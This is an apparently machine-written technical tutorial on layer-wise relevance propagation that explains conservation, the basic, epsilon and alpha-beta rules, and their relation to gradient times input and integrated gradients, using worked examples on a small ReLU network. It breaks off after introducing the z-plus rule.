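# Layer-wise relevance propagation: its rules, and how the epsilon rule relates to gradient times input and integrated gradients

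## Attribution and the conservation of relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a trained neural network. It starts from the network's output score, such as an image classifier's score for the class "cat", and passes that score backwards, layer by layer, until every input has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels and the shares form a heatmap. Later work extended it to other kinds of input. For example, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) applied it to a model that answers questions about pictures, where the explanation covers both the words of the question and regions of the picture.

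LRP is a family of rules that share a requirement called conservation, meaning that the total relevance, the sum of all the shares, stays the same from one layer to the next. Conservation fixes only this total, so the individual shares depend heavily on the choice of rule.

### Layers, logits and a small network

Bach and colleagues describe a network as a stack of layers. A neuron $j$ takes the activations $a_i$ of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products together with a bias $b_j$, and puts the result through a nonlinear function $g$:

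$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = g(z_j).$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the pre-activation of neuron $j$. In the lowest layer, the activations are the inputs $x_i$. The most important nonlinearity for LRP is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $g(t) = \max(0, t)$. Convolutional layers fit the same description, because a convolution is also a weighted sum.

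A classifier usually computes one score per class, the logit, and a softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. LRP normally starts from the logit. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason that applies to attribution in general. Suppose a model adds two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and converts the sum into a probability with a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax. When both inputs are zero, the probability is 0.5. With inputs 100 and 0 it is practically 1, and the whole rise of 0.5 is credited to $x_1$. With inputs 100 and 100 the probability is still practically 1, but the same rise is now split between two inputs, so the credit of $x_1$ drops to 0.25 although its value has not changed. Its contribution to the sum before the sigmoid is 100 in both cases. A drawback of using logits is that an input that raises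 every class's logit by the same amount receives credit for each class, even though it has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from each weight its average over the classes.

The following network, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, is small enough to check by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1), \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2.$$

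For the inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ the forward pass gives these values:

| Neuron | Contributions | Bias | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 from $x_1$, −1 from $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 2 from $x_1$, 2 from $x_2$ | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| $f$ (no ReLU) | 2 from $h_1$, 3 from $h_2$ | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The score to explain is 5. Two details of this network will cause problems later: the input $x_2$ lowers $h_1$ and raises $h_2$, and the bias of −1 at $h_2$ belongs to neither input.

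### Attribution, starting from the linear model

An attribution is a set of scores, one for each input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to one output of the network. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ there is an obvious candidate, the weight times the input:

$$R_i = w_i x_i.$$

Samek and colleagues list three advantages of scoring each feature in a linear model by its weight times its value. The scores add up to the output minus the bias, which remains unexplained. They depend on the input, so a feature can matter for one example and not for another. Their sign shows whether a feature supports the prediction (positive) or contradicts it (negative). The weight alone has none of these properties, since it is the same for every input.

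Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose $x_2$, because its weight is almost ten times as large. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes 105,000 of the predicted 115,000 dollars and $x_2$ only 10,000. LRP is concerned with attribution in this second sense, meaning how much each input contributed to the prediction. Ancona and colleagues show that all the methods they compare, including one LRP rule and the two gradient methods described next, give the same answer on a linear model and begin to disagree when the model is nonlinear.

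A deep network has no single weight per input. The closest substitute is the derivative of the output with respect to that input, and multiplying the two gives gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Shrikumar and colleagues read this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate uses the slope at only one point, so it can be badly wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the output is 1 and only one input could account for it.

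Their own method, integrated gradients, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the way to it. This requires a place to start from, the baseline $x'$: a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. The attribution is the input's difference from the baseline, times the average gradient on the straight line between them:

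$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\, dt.$$

In the one-ReLU network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average slope, one half, by the difference from the baseline, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full output.

That the sum comes out right is a general property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

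$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The chain rule shows that the integrated gradients attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + t(x - x')$ moves from the baseline to the input, and the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate over $t$ gives the total change in output, and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. The proof also works for a ReLU network, except in special cases where the network's kinks make up more than a negligible part of the line.

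The attributions from integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign one half to each input. With the baseline (1, 0), they assign 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ changes along the line. Both results are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different baseline. Zeros are the common default, but practitioners also use the average input, a sample from the training data or a blurred copy of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues advise picking a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that readers can interpret the attributions as shares of the output itself.

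According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness, the requirement that attributions sum to the correct total, gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) are more skeptical of completeness. They consider methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. They prove that, for reasonably rich classes of models, no one can use such a method to do reliably better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves when a feature changes slightly around the input. A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero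 attribution does not imply that the output is insensitive to it.

The one-ReLU network shows how this can happen. Integrated gradients give $x$ an attribution of 1 at $x = 2$, which correctly accounts for the change in output between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but a small step in either direction from $x = 2$ changes nothing. The theorem therefore counts against using attributions to predict the effect of small changes. It does not show that dividing up a score is meaningless, only that the division has a narrower meaning than many users assume.

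### LRP as a set of constraints

LRP also divides a score among the inputs, but its requirements apply inside the network, at every layer. Bach and colleagues give the output neuron a relevance equal to the score $f(x)$ and then require the relevances in each layer to add up to that same number:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)},$$

where $l$ numbers the layers and layer 1 holds the inputs. The relevance travels along the network's own connections, against the direction of the forward pass. Bach and colleagues call the amount that goes from neuron $j$ to one of its inputs $i$ a message, $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, and they impose a condition at each end of it:

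$$R_j = \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The equation on the left requires a neuron to divide all of its relevance among its inputs. The equation on the right defines a neuron's relevance as the sum of the messages it receives from the neurons it feeds. Summing the left equation over all neurons $j$ and the right equation over all neurons $i$ counts the same messages between the two layers, so both layers have the same total relevance.

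In the small network, the output neuron starts with a relevance of 5 and sends one message to $h_1$ and one to $h_2$. Each hidden neuron then sends one message to $x_1$ and one to $x_2$. If the bias takes no share, these six unknown messages must satisfy only three equations: the messages to $h_1$ and $h_2$ add up to 5, and the messages each hidden neuron sends add up to what it received. This leaves three free numbers, so any pair of input relevances that sums to 5 is allowed, such as 4 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, or 100 for $x_1$ and −95 for $x_2$.

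Bach and colleagues stress that their definition is neither an algorithm nor an optimisation problem with a distinct minimum, and that different algorithms with different results may satisfy it. In LRP, a rule is a formula for the messages, and it must specify whatever the constraints leave undecided.

Conservation resembles completeness, and Sarpong and Commey treat completeness as a consequence of it. But relevances add up to $f(x)$ under conservation, while attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ under completeness, so the two totals are equal only when the output at the baseline, $f(x')$, is zero. It is zero in the small network, because when both inputs are zero, the pre-activations are 0 and −1, both hidden neurons output 0, and so does $f$. The total is therefore 5 under both requirements.

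Whether LRP has a baseline depends partly on how one describes it. Bach and colleagues see an advantage in LRP needing no second point besides the input. Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as using a baseline, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) classes both LRP and gradient times input as methods with an implicit baseline. These descriptions are compatible because the user never supplies a reference input, but treating $a_i w_{ij}$ as a neuron's contribution means comparing its activation with zero.

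### Why conservation alone does not fix the answer

Bach and colleagues follow their definition with a counterexample to its sufficiency. They take a model with a single layer,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_d \alpha_d\, \phi_d(x_d),$$

in which each feature $x_d$ passes through some function $\phi_d$ of its own and then receives a weight $\alpha_d$. One way to share out the score is by the absolute size of the terms:

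$$R_d = f(x)\, \frac{|\alpha_d \phi_d(x_d)|}{\sum_{d'} |\alpha_{d'} \phi_{d'}(x_{d'})|}.$$

The fractions add up to one, so the relevances add up to exactly $f(x)$, as conservation requires. (If every term is zero, each feature gets an equal share of the bias.) But the fractions are never negative, so no feature's relevance can have the opposite sign to $f(x)$. When the classifier detects a cat, for example, no pixel can count as evidence against a cat.

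The pre-activation of $h_1$, taken as a small linear model by itself, makes the defect concrete. Its score is $x_1 - x_2 = 1$, with contributions of 2 and −1. The absolute-value formula assigns two thirds to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$. Yet $x_2$ lowers the score: without it, the score would be 2. Bach and colleagues set a more sensible division against this one, in which each feature keeps its own term and the bias is spread evenly over the $V$ features:

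$$R_d = \frac{b}{V} + \alpha_d\, \phi_d(x_d).$$

This gives 2 and −1. The sum is again 1, so conservation cannot tell the two answers apart.

Bach and colleagues mention a further constraint that might repair the definition. When a neuron's relevance and the sum of its incoming contributions are both positive, a larger positive contribution should never receive less relevance than a smaller one. All the formulas they propose for neural networks satisfy this constraint, but so does the absolute-value formula, which also ranks positive contributions by size. A constraint on signs would exclude that formula. They discuss the signs of their messages but explicitly choose not to include them in the definition, so different rules can treat negative contributions in quite different ways.

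Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat relevance as a flow through the network in which the amount entering each hidden neuron equals the amount leaving it, much like Kirchhoff's current law for electrical circuits. Many flows satisfy this condition, so they select one by fixing a reference, a set of numbers taken from the forward pass, one per connection. Relevance is divided at each neuron in proportion to these numbers, and each classical rule corresponds to one choice of reference. If the reference contains no negative numbers, every input receives either zero relevance or relevance of the same sign as the output, however deep the network is. This generalizes the 2015 counterexample. A reference with both positive and negative numbers can produce relevance of both signs.

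Their theorem guarantees a unique flow for a chosen reference but gives no basis for choosing one. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that it also does not guarantee faithfulness, meaning that the attributions match what the network actually uses. Their measurements on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, support this. The rules they compare all conserve the output to within rounding error, but the resulting maps differ in sign, in where they place the relevance and in faithfulness.

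## The basic rule and the epsilon constant

Conservation leaves three free numbers in the small network, and a rule has to supply them. The simplest rule divides each neuron's relevance in the same proportions in which its inputs built up its pre-activation. Bach and colleagues write the message from neuron $j$ to its input $i$ as

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

Later papers call this the basic rule, or LRP-0. An input that supplied 40% of the pre-activation gets 40% of the relevance $R_j$, and an input whose contribution has the opposite sign from the pre-activation gets a share with the opposite sign from $R_j$. The nonlinearity $g$ affects the result only through $R_j$, so the rule works even where $g$ has no derivative. Bach and colleagues consider these proportions sensible for increasing nonlinearities with $g(0) = 0$, such as the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent.

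In the small network, the output neuron splits its relevance of 5 into 2 for $h_1$ and 3 for $h_2$. The pre-activation of $h_1$ is 1, made up of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 2 becomes 4 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. The pre-activation of $h_2$ is 3, with a contribution of 2 from each input, so its relevance of 3 becomes 2 for each. The messages sum to 6 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

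The 0 is reasonable because the score stays at 5 if $x_2$ drops from 1 to 0, with $h_1$ rising to 2 and $h_2$ falling to 1. The 6 is odder because it exceeds the whole score.

### What the bias absorbs

The extra 1 comes from the bias of $h_2$. The contributions of a neuron's inputs add up to $z_j - b_j$, while the rule divides by $z_j$. Summing the messages therefore gives

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_j - b_j}{z_j}\, R_j = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

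The bias absorbs the fraction $b_j / z_j$ of the neuron's relevance. When the bias and the pre-activation have opposite signs, this fraction is negative and the inputs receive more relevance than the neuron had. For $h_2$ the fraction is −1/3, so the inputs receive 4 when the neuron's relevance is 3. This increase has no upper limit. With a bias of −9 and a pre-activation of 1, for example, the inputs would receive ten times the neuron's relevance.

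*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which applies LRP to recurrent networks, describes the bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1 and the bias as its weight. This neuron receives a share of the relevance like any other, but it has no connections to a lower layer, so its relevance stays there. Including that relevance gives the correct total, 6 + 0 − 1 = 5.

Bach and colleagues mention that the bias's relevance can be redistributed to the inputs if necessary. Splitting the −1 evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives 5.5 and −0.5, which add up to 5, but $x_2$ then counts as evidence against the output because of a constant unrelated to it. Leaving the relevance with the bias is common. For example, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents an R toolbox, defines the basic rule with the bias in the denominator and does not add it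 to any input's contribution.

An exact sum is still useful for finding programming errors. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that the relevances add up to the logit only if all biases are zero, and they suggest setting the biases to zero to check an implementation. The small network passes this check. Without its bias, $h_2$ is 4 and the score is 6, and the basic rule again gives 6 and 0, which add up to the score.

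### Pre-activations near zero

The basic rule has a second weakness, which Sarpong and Commey describe as numerical instability near zero. Suppose that $x_2$ is 1.99 instead of 1. The contributions to $h_1$ are now 2 and −1.99, which nearly cancel and leave a pre-activation of 0.01. The neuron contributes only 0.02 of the score of 5 (0.4%), and its relevance is 0.02. But the ratios $z_{ij}/z_j$ are 200 and −199, so its messages are 4 and −3.98, and the first of these is the largest message that either input receives.

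These messages stay finite only because the relevance of $h_1$ shrinks along with its pre-activation. Bach and colleagues warn that the messages can grow without bound if the relevance does not shrink. This can happen with the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its pre-activation is zero. When the pre-activation is exactly zero, the formula may even become zero divided by zero, for instance in a neuron without a bias whose inputs all come from a black patch of an image. The computer then returns an invalid number, which makes every sum that includes it invalid too.

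Bach and colleagues deal with both problems by adding a constant $\varepsilon \ge 0$, which they call a stabiliser, to the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j & \text{if } z_j \ge 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j - \varepsilon}\, R_j & \text{if } z_j < 0. \end{cases}$$

This is the epsilon rule, or LRP-ε. With $\varepsilon = 0$ it is the basic rule again.

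The two cases ensure that $\varepsilon$ always moves the denominator away from zero. Adding $\varepsilon = 1$ to a pre-activation of −1, for example, would make the denominator zero. Some papers, including *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, print the formula with a plain $+\varepsilon$. This makes no difference in a hidden ReLU layer, because a neuron with a negative pre-activation outputs zero and has no relevance to pass on. It matters for an output that can be negative, such as a forecast or the logit of an unlikely class.

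Programmers often write both cases as one, with the denominator $z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)$. Under the usual mathematical convention, $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$, so the denominator would still be zero when $z_j = 0$. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) avoids this by defining $\mathrm{sign}(0)$ as 1.

For a positive pre-activation, the messages now add up to

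$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_j - b_j}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j + \varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon}\right),$$

and for a negative one $-\varepsilon$ takes the place of $\varepsilon$. The stabiliser therefore absorbs relevance much as a bias does, and it absorbs all of it as $\varepsilon$ becomes very large. So the epsilon rule violates conservation by design. In return, the messages are bounded.

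With $\varepsilon = 1$ in both layers of the small network, and $x_2$ back at 1, the calculation runs as follows:

| Neuron | Relevance | Denominator | Messages | Absorbed by ε | Absorbed by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 5 | 5 + 1 | 1.67 to $h_1$, 2.50 to $h_2$ | 0.83 | 0 |
| $h_1$ | 1.67 | 1 + 1 | 1.67 to $x_1$, −0.83 to $x_2$ | 0.83 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 2.50 | 3 + 1 | 1.25 to $x_1$, 1.25 to $x_2$ | 0.625 | −0.625 |

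The inputs end up with about 2.92 and 0.42, a total of 3.33 out of 5.

### Why the map changes shape

If $\varepsilon$ only made the numbers smaller, then multiplying the result by a constant would recover the basic rule's map. But no constant turns 2.92 and 0.42 into 6 and 0. The reason becomes clear when the epsilon rule is split into two factors, here for a positive pre-activation:

$$\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j = \frac{z_j}{z_j + \varepsilon} \cdot \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

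The second factor, together with $R_j$, is the basic rule's message. The first is a damping factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the neuron's pre-activation $z_j$. It is close to 1 when $z_j$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, one half when $z_j = \varepsilon$, and close to 0 when $z_j$ is much smaller. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a neuron with a pre-activation of 1 passes on 99% of the relevance it would under the basic rule, and a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.001 passes on 9%. Bassi and colleagues call this factor the attenuated step function, because it replaces the step from 0 to 1 in the derivative of the ReLU with a gradual rise.

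In the small network with $\varepsilon = 1$, the damping factor is 1/2 at $h_1$, 3/4 at $h_2$ and 5/6 at the output. The output factor applies to every path, so it only rescales the map, but the two hidden-layer factors differ and so change the relative relevance of the inputs. Under the basic rule, $x_2$ received −2 through $h_1$ and +2 through $h_2$, which cancelled. Damping in the hidden layer changes these to −1 and +1.5. $x_2$ therefore gains positive relevance only because its negative effect runs through $h_1$, the more weakly driven neuron.

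A larger $\varepsilon$ strengthens this effect:

| ε in both layers | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 5.94 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.46 | 0.12 | 2% |
| 1 | 2.92 | 0.42 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 39% |

As $\varepsilon$ grows, the relevances go to zero, but their ratio approaches 5 to 2. When $\varepsilon$ is very large, the damping factor is almost exactly $z_j/\varepsilon$, so each hidden neuron counts in proportion to its pre-activation. Weighting the two paths by 1 and 3 gives 4·1 + 2·3 = 10 for $x_1$ and −2·1 + 2·3 = 4 for $x_2$.

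Depth also matters, because each neuron along a path multiplies the relevance by a damping factor. If every pre-activation on the path is ten times $\varepsilon$, each neuron passes on 10/11 of the relevance, or 91%, and only about 15% is left after 20 layers. A value of $\varepsilon$ that makes little difference in a shallow network can therefore greatly change the relevance map of a deep one.

### Two uses of one constant

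The constant $\varepsilon$ is used to prevent division by zero and to remove noise. When the aim is to prevent division by zero, $\varepsilon$ should be tiny compared with almost all pre-activations, so that every damping factor that matters stays close to 1. Arras and colleagues describe it as a small numerical stabiliser. Removing noise requires an $\varepsilon$ large enough to suppress a noticeable number of neurons.

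The argument that the epsilon rule removes noise relies on neurons like $h_1$ when $x_2$ is 1.99. Two large contributions nearly cancel there, and the basic rule turns a negligible relevance into two large messages of opposite sign. With $\varepsilon = 1$ at $h_1$, those messages shrink from 4 and −3.98 to about 0.04 and −0.04. A deep network has many such neurons. According to Samek and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ absorbs relevance when the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory, which makes the resulting maps sparser. They recommend the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the top layers of a convolutional network. They report that the epsilon rule works well in the fully connected layers near the output and in the topmost convolutional layers. They also give a theoretical reason for the rule, which is that $\varepsilon$ moves the reference point of a Taylor expansion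 at each neuron closer to the actual activations.

However, a large $\varepsilon$ can suppress real factors as well as noise. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* notes that it tends to keep only the most salient factors of an explanation. Real factors that are less salient can therefore be lost. In the small network at $x_2 = 1$, there is no noise to remove, and setting $x_2$ to zero does not change the score. Yet $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $x_2$ positive relevance, which makes the map worse by this simple test.

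Published values of $\varepsilon$ vary widely. Bach and colleagues show maps from an ImageNet classifier for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 100$. Bassi and colleagues suggest 0.01 for ReLU networks in general, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses 0.1 in every layer and calls that relatively large. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main drawback of the modified rules is that users have to adjust $\varepsilon$ and the other parameters to the dataset.

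### The same ε on another scale

None of these numbers means much without the size of the pre-activations, and a network's function does not determine that size. For a positive constant $c$, a ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. One can therefore multiply the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by $c$, divide the weights of the next layer by $c$, and get exactly the same output for every input. With $c = 10$, the small network becomes

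$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 - 10x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 + 20x_2 - 10), \qquad f = 0.2\,h_1 + 0.1\,h_2 .$$

The basic rule still gives 6 and 0, since the ratios $z_{ij}/z_j$ have not changed. But the pre-activations of the hidden neurons are now 10 and 30, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ their damping factors rise from 1/2 and 3/4 to 10/11 and 30/31, and the relevances change from 2.92 and 0.42 to 4.64 and 0.10. Multiplying the layer by $c$ has the same effect as dividing its $\varepsilon$ by $c$.

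Rescaling a single neuron can distort the relevances more. Suppose only $h_1$ is ten times larger and its outgoing weight is 0.2 instead of 2. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ then gives 4.28 to $x_1$ and −0.27 to $x_2$. The relevance of $x_2$ has changed sign, although the two networks compute the same function.

The rescaling example shows that a fixed, nonzero $\varepsilon$ can break implementation invariance even in a plain ReLU network. Implementation invariance is the property that networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey write that LRP has this property only for the standard rules on specific families of architectures.

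The underlying problem is that the damping factor depends on the size of a neuron's pre-activation, not on how much the neuron matters to the score. A neuron with a pre-activation of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 100 adds 10 to the score, yet setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ halves the relevance it passes back to its inputs.

A partial remedy is to make $\varepsilon$ a fixed fraction of the typical pre-activation in each layer, measured for example by the root mean square. Multiplying the whole layer by $c$ then also multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $c$, so the damping factors stay the same. This does not help when only one neuron changes scale. Making $\varepsilon$ proportional to each neuron's own pre-activation would remove the dependence on scale, but it would also give all neurons in a layer the same damping factor. The map would then be the basic rule's map multiplied by a constant, apart from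 neurons whose pre-activation is exactly zero.

### Experiments with different values of ε

Bach and colleagues left out the stabiliser when they computed maps for networks that recognise handwritten digits. They found that the stabiliser causes relevance to be lost between layers, particularly when the map explains the score of a digit other than the one in the picture. This may be partly because the score of a wrong class can be close to zero, in which case $\varepsilon$ absorbs most of the relevance in the first step, at the output neuron.

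In a shallow network, even a fairly large $\varepsilon$ may change little. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests a network with three hidden ReLU layers that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables. The training data had unit variance, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ was a tenth of the typical input. Across 500 states, the attributions had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, which is what the basic rule gives in such a network, and 0.90 when signs were ignored. So the epsilon rule kept most of the pattern, though it is unclear from the correlations alone whether the remaining differences were noise or signal.

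The clearest evidence that $\varepsilon$ helps in deep networks comes from using LRP maps in training. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) tried to stop image classifiers from relying on the background, such as the letters and marks that hospitals put on X-rays. During training, their method computes an LRP map for every class and penalises relevance outside the object of interest. It uses the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in every layer except the first, which has its own rule. For comparison, they trained networks with a penalty on gradient times input, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0$.

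To test the networks, they added a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image, so that the shape revealed the class. In the hardest test, the shapes indicated the wrong class. The table gives the F1 scores for that test, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Network | No penalty | Penalty on gradient times input | Penalty on epsilon-rule maps |
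|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dog breeds | VGG-19 | 0.071 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| Chest X-rays | DenseNet121 | 0.195 | 0.417 | 0.775 |
| Attributes of faces | DenseNet121 | 0.398 | 0.503 | 0.807 |

$\varepsilon$ made practically no difference with the 19-layer VGG-19 but a large difference with the 121-layer DenseNet121. Bassi and colleagues attribute this to noise, since gradient times input becomes noisier in deeper networks and $\varepsilon$ suppresses mainly the neurons with small activations.

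In their follow-up work on Faster ISNet, a quicker version of the training method, epsilon-type maps again gave better results than gradient times input. On handwritten digits with misleading background pixels, an 18-layer network trained with gradient times input reached an accuracy of 0.949, while two versions trained only on epsilon-type maps reached 0.967 and 0.983. On 120 dog breeds, a 50-layer network trained with gradient times input reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.55, where 0.5 means guessing. The same two epsilon-type versions reached 0.80 and 0.86. Bassi and colleagues report that training on gradient times input did not effectively converge in this case.

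These comparisons do not isolate $\varepsilon$ completely, because the deeper networks also had different tasks and, in the original study, the special rule in the first layer was another difference. The experiments also measure how well a map works as a training target. A noisy map can be a poor target and still accurately describe what a finished network does, so the experiments are only indirect evidence that a larger $\varepsilon$ gives more faithful explanations.

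Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, train a small student network to reproduce the LRP maps of a more reliable teacher network. They caution that too large an $\varepsilon$ can also harm the explanation of important features. They write that the two networks' maps would ideally agree for every value of $\varepsilon$. Computing many maps per image would take too much computation, so they draw a new $\varepsilon$ at random for each training image and use it for both networks.

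## Rules that weight positive and negative contributions differently

The epsilon rule keeps messages bounded by absorbing relevance. Bach and colleagues also propose a way to bound them without this loss. Messages become large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so their method sums the two groups separately and distributes relevance within each.

### The alpha-beta rule and its two notations

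Let $z_{ij}^+ = \max(0, z_{ij})$ be the positive part of a contribution and $z_{ij}^- = \min(0, z_{ij})$ its negative part, and split the bias in the same way. The two totals at neuron $j$ are

$$z_j^+ = \sum_i z_{ij}^+ + b_j^+, \qquad z_j^- = \sum_i z_{ij}^- + b_j^- .$$

The alpha-beta rule applies the basic rule to each group and weights the results:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

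Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so no message can exceed $\alpha R_j$ or $\beta R_j$ in size. At $x_2 = 1.99$, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the rule splits $h_1$'s relevance of 0.02 into 0.04 and −0.02, whereas the basic rule splits it into 4 and −3.98.

The formula above uses the later notation, as do Samek and colleagues. The 2015 paper puts a plus sign in front of $\beta$ and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the two notations differ only in the sign of $\beta$. The setting that *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) abbreviates as α2β1 is therefore $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in the original notation. The R toolbox presented in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* still uses the original notation.

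Confusing the two notations can change the sign of an input's relevance. Bach and colleagues illustrate their rule with $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$. In their notation, these values split $h_1$'s relevance of 2 (at $x_2 = 1$) into 1 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets positive relevance even though it lowers the neuron's activation. In the later notation, $\beta$ is normally zero or positive, so an input that lowers an active neuron never gets positive relevance from it if the neuron's own relevance is positive.

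### When the rule creates relevance

Ignoring biases, the positive group receives $\alpha R_j$ and the negative group receives $-\beta R_j$, which add up to $R_j$ because $\alpha - \beta = 1$. This assumes that both groups exist. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction is zero divided by zero. If that fraction is set to zero, the neuron redistributes $\alpha R_j$, which is more than it received unless $\beta = 0$.

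The output neuron of the small network is such a case, since its contributions are 2 and 3. With α2β1, it sends 4 to $h_1$ and 6 to $h_2$, so the total relevance is 10 although the score is 5. In the hidden layer, $h_1$ then sends 8 to $x_1$ and −4 to $x_2$, while $h_2$ sends 6 to each input and −6 to its bias. The inputs receive 14 and 2, and including the bias brings the total to 10, still twice the score.

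In a deep network, the doubling can repeat at every neuron that has only positive contributions. One remedy is to set $\beta = 0$ at such neurons. Another is to use the basic rule at the output and α2β1 only in the hidden layer. In the small network, this second remedy gives 7 and 1, with −3 for the bias, which add up to the correct total of 5.

### The z-plus, gamma and flat rules

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the alpha-beta rule becomes the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

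$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\, R_j .$$

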